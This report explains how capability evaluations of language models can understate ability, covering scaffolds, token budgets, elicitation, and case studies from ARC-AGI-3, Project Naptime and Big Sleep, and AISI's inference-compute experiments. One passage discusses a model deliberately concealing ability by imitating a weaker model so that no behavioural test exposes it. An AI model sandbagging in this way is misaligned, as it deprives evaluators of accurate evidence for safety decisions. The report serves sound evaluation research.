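# What capability evaluations miss when an AI system's ability comes from outside the trained model

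## How capability evaluations work, and the routes by which ability can arrive outside them

A capability evaluation tests what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do, such as find a flaw in software or plan a laboratory experiment. Companies, governments and independent testers run these tests on large language models, the technology behind chatbots and coding assistants, and use the scores to decide what safeguards a model needs. Propensity evaluations measure how a system tends to behave, which can vary independently of its ability. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 primer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, points out that a model that obediently helps a criminal is doing what its user wants but is still dangerous.

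A typical capability evaluation tests one trained model in one set-up at one time. The same model can do more if someone later gives it a better surrounding program, new tools, more computation or further training, and the original score will not reflect the change.

### From a trained model to a working system

Developers build a language model in stages. In pre-training, they train a neural network, a mathematical structure with billions of adjustable parameters, or weights, on very large amounts of text and other data. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model. In post-training, they prepare the base model for use by training it on worked examples and applying reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. The weights of most current models then stay fixed until the next round of training.

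A set of weights on its own only turns text into more text. Engineers make it act by writing a scaffold, a program around the model that feeds it context, runs its tools and determines when it stops. Many sources call this a "harness". The tools may include a command line, a web browser or a debugger. When the model's output contains a command, the scaffold executes it and returns the result as new input, and the loop repeats. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so on a long job the scaffold may also replace the older part of the working record with a summary, which is called compaction.

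Inference compute and fine-tuning also affect what the system can do. Inference compute is the computation spent while the model works on a task, usually counted in tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). Since late 2024, developers have trained "reasoning" models to write out intermediate steps before they answer, and these models often do better when they are allowed to write more. Fine-tuning is further training of a trained model, usually on a small amount of data. Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its parameters.

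### One evaluation run, from task to score

*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a 2026 engineering guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives an example of a common type of task. A program has a fault that lets people log in with an empty password, and the system under test must fix it. The tester puts the code into a clean, isolated environment and starts one attempt, or trial. The scaffold passes the instructions to the model, which reads files, edits them and runs checks, while a transcript records each step. A grader then examines the outcome, which is the state of the environment after the attempt. Here, automated tests check that the program now rejects an empty password. A separate program, the evaluation harness, runs many such tasks and adds up the results. Anthropic notes that the score is for the model and its scaffold working together.

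The tester makes many choices in an evaluation. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, covers most of them. Before the run, the tester picks the tasks and their number, and decides how well they can represent the ability of real concern. The tester also chooses the wording and format of the prompt, the sampling settings (which control how much chance enters the choice of each token) and the reasoning effort. The company that hosts the model matters too, because hosts may serve the same weights at lower numerical precision or accept shorter inputs. The tester must also decide whether to leave the model's safeguards on, since a refusal can look like an inability in the final score. Someone must also choose the scaffold and the tools, though the guide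 refers readers elsewhere for scaffold design.

Testers also cap the turns, tokens, time or money that one attempt may use. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), states that caps keep tests affordable and comparable, and that testers who use them tacitly assume a larger budget would hardly change the result.

The tester also chooses a grader (a program, another language model or a person), the number of trials per task and how to combine their results. The method of combining them can change the result greatly. If a system succeeds in 75% of its trials and gets three attempts at a task, the chance that all three succeed is 0.75³, or about 42%, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%. The 42% figure matters to a firm that wants a dependable customer-service agent, while the 98% figure matters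 to an attacker who needs to break in only once.

Making models easy to compare can conflict with measuring the most each can do. A static benchmark allows easy comparison because it scores a fixed set of tasks under one fixed set-up, but a prompt that suits one model may suit another badly. Elicitation, the work of getting a model to show the most it can do, requires the tester to adapt the set-up to the model. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists the usual techniques, including prompts that break a task into parts, access to tools, generating several candidate answers and keeping the best, and groups of model instances that criticise one another's work. This tuning can overfit, so NAAIMES advises testers to tune on one part of the tasks, typically 70 to 80%, and to report results only from a part they have left untouched.

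Capability evaluations have no settled standard. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft guide that the US standards agency NIST opened for comment in January 2026, says that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge".

### Why a failed test gives only a lower bound

Let *s*(*M*, *c*) be the success rate of model *M* in configuration *c*, which includes the prompt, scaffold, tools, token budget and any fine-tuning. An evaluation measures *s*(*M*, *c*₀) for the one configuration *c*₀ that the tester built. Someone worried about harm wants to know the highest value of *s*(*M*, *c*) over the set *C* of all configurations that users or attackers could build. Because *c*₀ is a member of *C*, the measured score cannot exceed that maximum (sampling error aside), but it can fall short by an amount called the elicitation gap.

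If the model solves the task once without cheating, the tester therefore knows that it can do so in at least one configuration. A failure is evidence about *c*₀ but shows very little about the other configurations in *C*. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, attribute this difficulty to the lack of any principled way to tell whether a tester has elicited a capability as well as possible. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic evaluations, concludes that a capability claim that omits how the testers elicited the ability is really a claim about a testing configuration.

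Safety decisions need an upper bound instead. Developers increasingly justify a release with a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe. Such arguments often assume that a model which did not show a dangerous ability in testing is unlikely to cause harm with it, and that assumption holds only if the test came close to the maximum over *C*. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines a capability evaluation as one that produces a number which the model's score on some measure of risk will not exceed in a given deployment, and many published scores do not meet that definition.

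OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, treats any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in real use, according to a passage reproduced in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* replied that the whole point of such tests is to bound capabilities from above. The framework sets capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the developer must strengthen its safeguards. Its "Critical" level for cybersecurity covers models that can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems. In 2026, OpenAI reported that preliminary results for its then unreleased model Astra were strong enough that it "cannot rule out" this level. No test had shown that Astra reached it, but OpenAI lacked an upper bound that would have placed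 the model below it.

A weaker upper bound may be possible. Barnett and Thiergart accept that if testers are better than any attacker at eliciting dangerous abilities, perhaps because they have a version of the model without safety training or can fine-tune it, then their failure is some evidence that attackers will fail too. This limits *C* to what an attacker can build. The argument fails once the weights are public or stolen, and it is weak against a well-funded state. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) treats a provider's inability to bound what outsiders will elicit as the best argument for limiting who can access a model.

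Even unlimited elicitation could miss ability that a model deliberately conceals. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) describes both the tester and the model by the distinctions each can draw between inputs. A model that cannot tell two inputs apart must answer both in the same way, and a tester who can tell them apart will notice this by trying both. But a model that draws finer distinctions than its tester can ignore them and answer as a weaker model would, so no behavioural test can expose an exact imitation of a weaker model. The proof concerns idealised agents that carry no memory from one question to the next, and drawing the relevant distinctions is necessary but not sufficient for doing a task. Still, a low score caused by deliberate concealment looks the same as one caused by a poor scaffold, and improving the scaffold helps only when the scaffold is the cause.

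### Gains that do not come from the base model

The set *C* also grows after the test, as people invent scaffolds, buy computation and connect models to new things. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, uses the term "non-model gains" for capability improvements that do not come from pre-training or standard post-training. It describes three kinds that already exist and three that may become prominent later.

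| Gain | What someone adds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inference | More computation while the model works | With a new inference technique, a small Qwen3 model performed on a par with larger reasoning models such as o3-mini |
| Systems | Scaffolds, tools, elaborate prompting, fine-tuning for a narrow use | Big Sleep, a language model with a code browser and a debugger, found a software flaw nobody had known about |
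| Asset | Restricted data, expertise or hardware | Classified records of undisclosed software flaws (a hypothetical case) |
| Embodiment (possible later) | Sensors and moving parts | A language model that controls a general-purpose robot |
| Continual learning (possible later) | New knowledge acquired during use, typically through changes to the weights | A model that drifts into unsafe behaviour after its release |
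| Diffusion (possible later) | Very many systems that interact | Chain reactions among AI agents in financial markets |

These gains often occur together. An AI agent that hunts for software flaws, for instance, needs both a suitable scaffold and enough computation to try many attacks. The gains differ in who can obtain them. Anyone who can pay for the computation can get inference gains. A good scaffold takes skill to design, but others can freely copy it once they know the recipe. Asset gains are limited to the few organizations that hold the asset, many of them parts of government, and this restricted access makes it very hard for an outside tester to estimate the size of those gains.

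Goemans and colleagues count narrow fine-tuning as a systems gain, along with scaffolds and tools. The term "non-model" fits fine-tuning only loosely, because fine-tuning changes the model's weights. Mahran instead separates fine-tuning from scaffolds and tools, because for someone who studies the bare model, a new scaffold or a tool's result is another input to the same agent, while fine-tuning produces a different agent. Goemans and colleagues' wider grouping makes sense for governance. Rules can target the few companies that can afford pre-training, but fine-tuning comes afterwards, costs far less and may happen where the developer cannot see it.

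One objection is that the base model still limits what any addition can achieve. Many of the striking demonstrations, including Big Sleep, used models at or near the frontier, and Goemans and colleagues agree that most systems built on such models do not meaningfully extend what AI can do. They answer that more people can reach dangerous results even if the highest attainable level does not rise. This concedes much of the objection, but testers still have a problem, because a model that scored just under a threshold needs only a small gain to pass it.

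### Ability the test suppressed, and ability that someone added

Evaluations can miss ability in two ways. In the first, the model already has the ability but the test set-up suppresses it. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark for AI agents. A researcher then found that the grader rejected "96.12" because the reference answer was "96.124991…", that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that some tasks involved chance and so could not be reproduced exactly. The same model scored 95% after these faults were fixed and it was given a less restrictive scaffold. Anthropic does not say how much of the rise came from the scaffold and how much from the fixes.

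In the second kind of miss, something added later gives the system an ability that the model lacked. Suppose a government agency connects a model to its secret list of unpatched software flaws. The system can now use those flaws to attack programs, though the model itself had no information about them. A tester without the list could not have found this ability even after a year of refining prompts, because the model alone did not have it.

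Many real cases fall between suppressed ability and ability added later. Big Sleep's debugger let the system observe running programs, which a bare model cannot do, but the skill to interpret those observations must already have been in the model. Official definitions do not separate the two either. NAAIMES defines elicitation as "unlocking or enhancing" a model's abilities. The two nevertheless need different remedies. More careful elicitation before release can recover suppressed ability. To allow for later additions, a developer has to keep a safety margin below the threshold or test again when circumstances change, and both measures are part of designing an evaluation regime.

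A token budget that is too small suppresses ability by stopping an attempt before the model has finished. AISI and the security firm Irregular found that recent models continue to solve more cyber tasks at budgets far above the usual ones. In an example with invented figures, AISI describes a model that succeeds in 5% of attempts with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. If the developer had set its threshold at 20%, it would clear the model after the first test but need stronger safeguards after the second, even though the weights are the same and only the budget has changed.

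## Case reports: published scores that a different set-up overturned

In July 2026, OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small puzzle games that ordinary people can solve without training. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, a commentary on the release, called the figure "scandalous" for a model so good at mathematics and code. On 29 July, OpenAI reported that it had nearly tripled the model's score on the benchmark's public games by changing two settings in the surrounding program, without changing the weights. Most case reports begin when somebody doubts a published score and runs the same model again in a different set-up.

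### A benchmark of games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that François Chollet and Mike Knoop founded in 2024, released ARC-AGI-3, a set of games, in March 2026. Each game is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Players can move, click, undo or reset, depending on the game. They have to work out both the rules and the goal by trying things. The launch paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes 135 games: 25 public games for demonstration, 55 "semi-private" games for testing commercial models and 55 fully private games for a competition. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only those that at least two people finished.

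The score depends on how few actions a system needs. For each completed level, the foundation divides the number of actions a good first-time human player took by the number the system took, then squares the result. A system that takes 100 actions where the person took 10 gets (10/100)², or 1%, for that level. Later levels count for more, and the test stops a system once it has taken five times as many actions as the person. A system can therefore lose most of its marks without failing a level. If it takes twice as many actions as the person because it keeps working out the same rule, it gets a quarter of the credit.

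### What the official scaffold discarded

The official scaffold was deliberately plain. It sent the model each new board as text, along with earlier boards and the model's earlier replies, and offered no tools. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders describe reading some of Sol's attempts and finding two things missing from what the model received. They took the idea of reading attempts from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, which covered 160 attempts by two earlier models.

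One was the model's private reasoning, which the scaffold deleted after every action. In these games, that reasoning contains the model's guesses about what each object does and its plan for the next moves. On the next turn, Sol received the list of past moves and its own brief notes but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to interpret the game again each time.

The other was the early part of the game, because the scaffold dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. One board takes 4,096 characters, so about 40 boards fit. The launch paper mentions a level that takes about 50 actions at human pace, so the record of a single level could exceed that limit.

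*When the harness decides success* (Lencevicius, 2026) shows when such losses matter. In its experiment, a low-cost OpenAI model played invented episodes in which it saw a fact early and later needed it to choose among ten options. With the full record, it chose correctly in all 200 episodes. When the scaffold had dropped the fact but the model could look it up again, it did so and again got all 200 right. When it could not look the fact up, it got 15 of 200, roughly what guessing would give. A rule inferred from play in ARC-AGI-3 falls somewhere between these conditions. The model cannot look the rule up, but it can often repeat the moves that revealed it, and every repeated move counts against it in the scoring formula.

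OpenAI's version of the scaffold kept Sol's reasoning from turn to turn and compacted old messages instead of deleting them. On the 25 public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. Sol also wrote about one-sixth as many output tokens, because it no longer had to rethink the game from the start before each move. It finished all six levels of one game in which no frontier model had got past the first level with the official scaffold.

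The fair comparison is between 13.3% and 38.3%, since the 7.8% comes from the semi-private games. OpenAI had an obvious interest in the higher number, and the settings it recommended belong to a product it sells. But it also trains its models to work with retained reasoning and compaction and deploys them that way in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, so the test with the official scaffold measured the model under conditions that its main users never encounter.

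### GPT-6 Astra and the decision to publish two scores

Chollet accepted much of this. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he distinguished general settings that any customer can switch on, which he considered fair, from scaffolds "custom-made to solve the benchmark", which the official leaderboard bars. He conceded that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but thought this tolerable if testers report the settings and the cost.

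The foundation applied the idea in September to OpenAI's next model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results on the semi-private games for two scaffolds. The Standard scaffold is the same for every company and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes in its visible replies. The Provider Adapter uses context features designed by the model's developer, which for Astra are retained reasoning and compaction. The headline scores were 62.7% with the Standard scaffold and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. The full set of scores gives a better comparison because those two runs used different levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

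| Reasoning effort | Standard scaffold | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At equal effort, the gap runs from 36 points to about 80. ARC Prize tests each configuration once and does not average over runs, so any single figure could be some way off, and the odd dip at low effort may be chance. Chance cannot easily explain the gap itself, since the worst of six runs with the Provider Adapter beat the best of six without it by 34 points. Better elicitation also cost less here, although testers usually expect it to cost more: a run with the Provider Adapter cost about $17,000 to $23,000, and one with the Standard scaffold about $26,000 to $50,000. (Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, reports that the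 foundation revised five metrics after the launch. Both headline scores stood.)

The foundation now publishes both results with labels because they measure different things. The Standard scaffold compares models under one shared interface, while the Provider Adapter shows how well a model does with the features its developer built for it.

OpenAI had reported only the joint effect of its two settings. Lencevicius tried to separate them by testing Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on four public games, changing one part of the scaffold at a time. The average score was 9 with the Standard scaffold and 72 with the Provider Adapter. A scaffold that summarised old turns and kept the Standard instruction inviting the model to take notes scored 63 without any retained reasoning. When Lencevicius removed that instruction, the score fell to 36. This one sentence in the prompt may have added 27 points, but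 the evidence is weak because each average comes from one counted run per game, the Adapter was already known to help on all four games, and two runs of the same game in the same configuration scored 58 and 18.

The ARC Prize Foundation's *Results* page for November 2026 lists GPT-6.2 at 100.00%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. GPT-6.2 used the Provider Adapter, according to Faisal (2026) in *ARC Prize 2026*. When the benchmark launched eight months earlier, every model scored below 1%. Most of that rise must come from better models, because Astra reached 62.7% even with the Standard scaffold, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% with July's official scaffold.

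### Why the foundation wanted a minimal scaffold

The foundation had thought about scaffolds and had good reasons for keeping them out of the original test.

ARC-AGI-3 is meant to measure general intelligence, which the launch paper defines as the ability to deal with problems that a system was not specifically designed or trained for. Much of a scaffolded system's intelligence can come from the person who wrote the scaffold. To demonstrate this, the foundation released a scaffold that scores 100% on the public games by replaying recorded human moves. That score clearly doesn't reflect the model's ability, but the scaffold's contribution is less obvious in many other cases, such as a prompt with hints about typical game rules or a choice of tools that happens to suit grids. The foundation's human testers solved the games with no briefing and no tools. Chollet argues in The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3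 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* that a truly general system should manage under the same conditions.

The paper also predicts that developers will build sufficiently general scaffold ideas into their models, as happened with step-by-step reasoning, which began as a prompting technique and was later built into OpenAI's o1. If so, a benchmark with a minimal scaffold will measure the effect of such an idea once it is part of the model, and little is lost by waiting until then.

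The foundation also had evidence from before the launch, when it hired researchers to build general scaffolds around three games (ls20, ft09 and vc33) and then tested the scaffolds on public games the researchers had not seen. A team at Duke University built one that let the model search its own history of moves by writing Python code. With it, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game TR87. On another game, BP35, the same model scored 0% both with and without the scaffold. The paper concluded that performance on seen games "does not translate to unseen environments".

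The Decoder summarised this as 97.1% on a known game and 0% on an unfamiliar one, but TR87, the game with the 97.1% score, is not among the three games the scaffolds were built on, according to the paper. If TR87 was also new to the Duke team, their scaffold transferred to one unseen game and failed on another. That would still make a single scaffolded score a poor guide to general ability, because the benefit varies between games, but it would not show that a scaffold helps only on games its author knew.

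Later work from Duke supports the same conclusion. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor scaffold that writes every move and board to a log file, which the model can search with code. Using this scaffold, with up to 2,000 actions per game and the better of two runs counted, Anthropic's Fable 5 averaged 97.4% over all 25 public games. For the average to be that high, the newer model and scaffold together must have scored at least 35% on BP35. Opus 4.6 averaged 42.4% on the public games with a limit of 500 actions.

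The foundation's argument for subtracting the knowledge that people put into a scaffold applies to measuring how general a model is. A safety evaluation should count that knowledge, because an attacker will put it in too. A scaffold that works on only one type of target is weak evidence of general intelligence, but it is adequate for a criminal who cares about that type of target. The 7.8% was a defensible answer to Chollet's question, but it would have been dangerous to use it as a measure of what GPT-5.6 Sol could be made to do.

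### Earlier cases from 2024 and 2025

ARC's first benchmark, ARC-AGI-1, had produced a similar surprise two years earlier. In each of its static puzzles, the solver sees a few pairs of grids, infers the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. OpenAI's GPT-4o, answering directly, scored 5% on the semi-private puzzles. In June 2024, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*. His program had the same model write thousands of small Python programs for each puzzle, ran them all on the example pairs, had the model revise the most promising ones, and submitted the answers of programs that reproduced the examples. The 50% in the title refers to his score on public puzzles. On the semi-private set, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a score of 43.0%, at a cost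 of $40,000.

That same month, Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for unknown flaws in software, questioned a finding from Meta's security benchmark CyberSecEval 2 that language models were poor at exploiting memory errors. In *Project Naptime* (2024), Sergei Glazunov and Mark Brand argued that the benchmark tested the models without the resources any human researcher would use. Their scaffold, Naptime, gave the models a code browser, a debugger, a place to run Python scripts, room to reason over many steps and several independent attempts. The best score rose from 0.05 to 1.00 on the benchmark's buffer overflow tests and from 0.24 to 0.76 on its advanced memory corruption tests.

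Naptime grew into Big Sleep, a joint project with Google DeepMind. *From Naptime to Big Sleep* (2024) reports that the system found an exploitable memory error in SQLite, a widely used database program, and that SQLite's developers fixed it before it reached an official release. This case has no before-and-after score, but it shows that the ability Naptime had brought out on artificial test programs also worked on real software that experts had already searched.

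The third case is from mathematics. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest of six hard proof problems for school students, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro earned 31.6% of the marks in an outside evaluation that generated 32 solutions per problem and kept the one that looked best. Yichen Huang and Lin Yang, in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Capable of Winning Gold at IMO 2025* (2025), reported that the same model could solve five of the six without added tools or training. The model drafts a proof and improves it. It is then prompted to act as a strict examiner and list the errors, which it corrects. The checking and correction repeat until the proof passes several checks in a row.

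The earlier olympiad evaluation missed more than half of what the model could do, even though it selected from thirty-two attempts, which is more elicitation than most benchmarks allow.

### Which of these abilities did the tests suppress?

Some of these cases are examples of suppressed ability, and several mix suppressed with added ability.

| Case | Before | After | What changed, and who changed it | Kind |
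|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ARC-AGI-3 public games | 13.3% | 38.3% | Retained reasoning and compaction; OpenAI, the model's developer | Suppressed |
| GPT-6 Astra, ARC-AGI-3 semi-private games | 62.7% | 99.9% | The same two features; ARC Prize, the benchmark's owner | Suppressed |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025 olympiad | 31.6% of marks | 5 of 6 problems | Repeated self-checking; Huang and Yang, outside researchers | Mostly suppressed |
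| GPT-4o, ARC-AGI-1 semi-private puzzles | 5% | 43% | Thousands of programs, run and filtered; Greenblatt, outside researcher | Mixed |
| Best model on CyberSecEval 2 buffer overflow tests | 0.05 | 1.00 | Debugger, code browser, scripts, more attempts; Google's Project Zero | Mixed |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ARC-AGI-3 public games | 13.3% | 95.35% | Tools for simulating and planning each game; Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* | Suppressed, then added |

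The two settings in the ARC-AGI-3 cases restored working conditions that OpenAI's models have in ordinary use, and gave the models no information about games. The low scores therefore reflected the test's removal of those conditions. Huang and Yang's pipeline is nearly as clear a case, since Gemini wrote every proof and every criticism.

Greenblatt's case is harder to classify. GPT-4o wrote each successful program, so in one sense it could already solve those puzzles. But it could not identify the right program among the thousands it wrote without a Python interpreter to run them. Naptime, like Big Sleep, is a mixed case because its debugger supplied observations that the model still had to interpret.

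The model Sol was tested on the same public games with three set-ups. It scored 13.3% with the official scaffold, 38.3% with the memory features of its own product, and 95.35% with Schema, a scaffold by Zeng and colleagues. Schema has the model write each game's rules as an executable program, compare the program's predictions with what happened, and use the program to search for a winning plan. The rise to 38.3% came from restoring features that the model normally has. The much larger rise to 95.35% depended on a method that people had devised for games of this type, although the model still had to discover each game's rules itself.

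Chollet's distinction between general settings and custom scaffolds is close to the distinction between suppressed and added ability, and it suggests who could have caught each miss. A developer could have caught suppressed ability, because it knows how it trained its model and can check whether a tester's scaffold fits that training. Added ability was harder to anticipate, because nobody in the summer of 2024 could have given a tester a list of every program that an outsider might wrap around GPT-4o.

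### How far the cases can be trusted

A single honestly reported case can refute a claim that a system lacks an ability. But because of how such cases come to be published, it is very weak evidence of how often evaluations miss ability, or by how much.

People who build a scaffold and gain nothing from it rarely write that up, so a reader who knew only the successes would expect any added layer to help. Some evidence of failures does exist. On the foundation's community leaderboard, self-reported ARC-AGI-3 results for custom systems range from 5.2% to 100%. The lowest is from the foundation's own adaptation of a general-purpose agent, which had memory, could run code and cost $2,912. The entries use different models, so the spread does not reflect scaffolds alone. Lencevicius describes stronger evidence in a post by a competitor who started from the Duck, the scaffold that took first place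 in ARC Prize's mid-2026 milestone competition, and added one layer at a time. The competitor found that almost every layer scored at or below the starting score, within the noise.

Selection also happens within a single report. Schema ran every public game once, used more reasoning effort to rerun those that scored below 80, and kept the higher score. Fox and colleagues show how much selection can raise a score. With the same scaffold, GPT-5.5 averaged 41.2% in single runs and 60.1% when they kept the best of five. An attacker may well keep the best of five too, so the higher figure is a legitimate measure of risk. But if the "before" score comes from a single run, it is a mistake to credit the whole difference to the scaffold.

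A team can study the 25 public games for months, notice what tends to go wrong and adjust its prompt, without ever writing a solution into it. For this reason, the foundation refuses to put public-set scores on its official leaderboard. It has also given conflicting accounts of how hard the public games are compared with the others. In the launch paper, it calls them materially easier than the private games, but in its current testing policy, it calls them harder than the semi-private set and expects lower scores on them. Sol's scores of 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones fit the launch paper's account. Outsiders therefore can't reliably use a gain on the public set to estimate the gain on unseen games.

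Even a scaffold built in good faith contains some of its author's knowledge, and the amount varies widely. Fox and colleagues count about 600 lines of instructions in one rival system and about 30 in their own. In those 30 lines they still tell the model that a rising score means a cleared level, that most games have a step limit, and that looking for connected shapes on the board may help. The prompts in the first version of Huang and Yang's olympiad paper also suggested a method for two of the problems, induction for one and coordinate geometry for the other. Huang and Yang later showed that these hints were unnecessary by obtaining both solutions without them, a check that few other reports include.

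Case reports are also biased by which scores people choose to question. Bigio and Sanders looked into ARC-AGI-3 because they were puzzled that a model which had solved open problems in mathematics did so badly at puzzle games, and because the low score was public and embarrassing. A low score on a test of dangerous ability is usually what the developer hoped for, so it embarrasses nobody, and there may be no better-known achievement that makes it look odd. If people question scores mainly out of surprise or self-interest, published corrections will cluster on benchmarks where companies want high scores, and the tests used to decide safeguards will have the fewest. Counting case reports therefore cannot show how large the errors on those tests are. Measuring those errors requires experiments in which the tester chooses the models, tasks and set-ups before seeing any results.

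## Experiments that vary how much computation a model may use

Extra inference compute is the easiest source of post-test gains to study in controlled experiments, because a tester can raise the token budget and change nothing else. AISI has done much of this work. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports its broadest experiment, which tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks with budgets far above the usual ones. The paper also reviews 61 published sources that report or describe tests on the same benchmarks. Of these, 42 gave no token limit, so readers cannot tell whether a failed attempt was simply too short.

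### Seven benchmarks under one protocol

For the main experiment, the team tested three successive models each from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and OpenAI (GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4). All six came out between May 2025 and March 2026, and newer models have since overtaken them. Each model worked on five benchmarks: TerminalBench (command-line tasks), SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software projects), FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics problems), Humanity's Last Exam (specialist questions from many academic fields) and the hard part of HealthBench (medical conversations that a grading model marks against doctors' criteria).

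Every attempt used the same simple scaffold. It allowed 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt, depending on the benchmark, and compacted the working record whenever it passed 130,000 tokens. A model could submit up to 999 answers in one attempt, but a second model ended the attempt if three or more consecutive answers were equivalent.

Each model attempted every task ten times. In five attempts, it received only confirmation that its answer had been saved. In the other five, it received feedback on whether the answer was correct (or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned), and the attempt ended with the first fully correct answer.

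The remaining two benchmarks test hacking. One is a suite of 71 "capture-the-flag" tasks, in which the system must break into a target and retrieve a hidden string. The other, The Last Ones, is a single long attack on a simulated company network. For both, the team reused results that AISI had already collected from a partly different set of models, under a similar protocol and always with feedback on success.

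### How to read a success curve

McFadyen and colleagues report their results as a cumulative success curve, which gives the share of attempts that have succeeded by the time each has used *t* tokens. Let *s*ᵢ be the final score of attempt *i* (1 for a success, 0 for a failure), and let *κ*ᵢ be the number of tokens the attempt had used when it first reached that score. For *N* attempts, the curve is

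*S*(*t*) = (1/*N*) × Σ *s*ᵢ · [*κ*ᵢ ≤ *t*],

where the square bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 if it does not.

In an invented example, a model makes four attempts, each capped at 10 million tokens. Three succeed, after 0.4 million, 3 million and 8 million tokens, and the fourth never does. The success rate therefore rises from 0% to 25% at 0.4 million tokens, to 50% at 3 million and to 75% at 8 million. A tester who had stopped every attempt at 1 million tokens would have reported 25% for the same model instead of 75%.

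To check whether a curve is still rising when the test ends, the team computes its slope over the last doubling of the budget:

*g* = (*S*(cap) − *S*(cap/2)) / log₁₀ 2.

The result is in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. In the example, *g* = (75 − 50)/0.301, or about 83. If C had succeeded after 4 million tokens, the final score would still be 75%, but the score at 5 million tokens would also be 75%, so the slope would be zero.

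McFadyen and colleagues describe the remaining growth as weak if *g* is below 1, meaning that the last doubling added less than about 0.3 points. On a small benchmark, whether *g* falls below 1 can easily depend on chance. FrontierMath contributed only 12 tasks with five attempts at each, or 60 attempts in total, so a single success in the second half of the budget adds 1.7 points and raises *g* to about 5.5.

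The method saves computation because the results for every smaller budget come from the same long attempts. It assumes that the model would have worked the same way under a tighter limit. The curve also cannot fall, because an attempt still counts as correct even if the model later replaces a right answer with a wrong one.

### What the usual budgets miss

The table gives the average gain from raising the budget from the level typical of published tests to the larger one in this experiment. Published tests on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro limit time or turns instead of tokens, so McFadyen and colleagues estimated the equivalent token ranges from their own runs and measured the gain from the top of each range. The last column gives the gain per tenfold increase in budget.

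| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| TerminalBench | 0.9 to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 0.5 to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench (hard part) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

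On FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, models scored about 12 points lower with the typical computation budget than with a larger one. Both gaps are averages over six models, with a spread of 10 or 11 points. Newer models may have seen some of the FrontierMath problems in training.

TerminalBench's gain looks small mainly because it was measured over only a 1.4-fold increase in tokens, from 7.3 million to 10 million. Its rate of gain was not far below FrontierMath's, although such a short range gives only a rough estimate. All six models were still improving on TerminalBench at the cap. Scores on SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench were close to flat.

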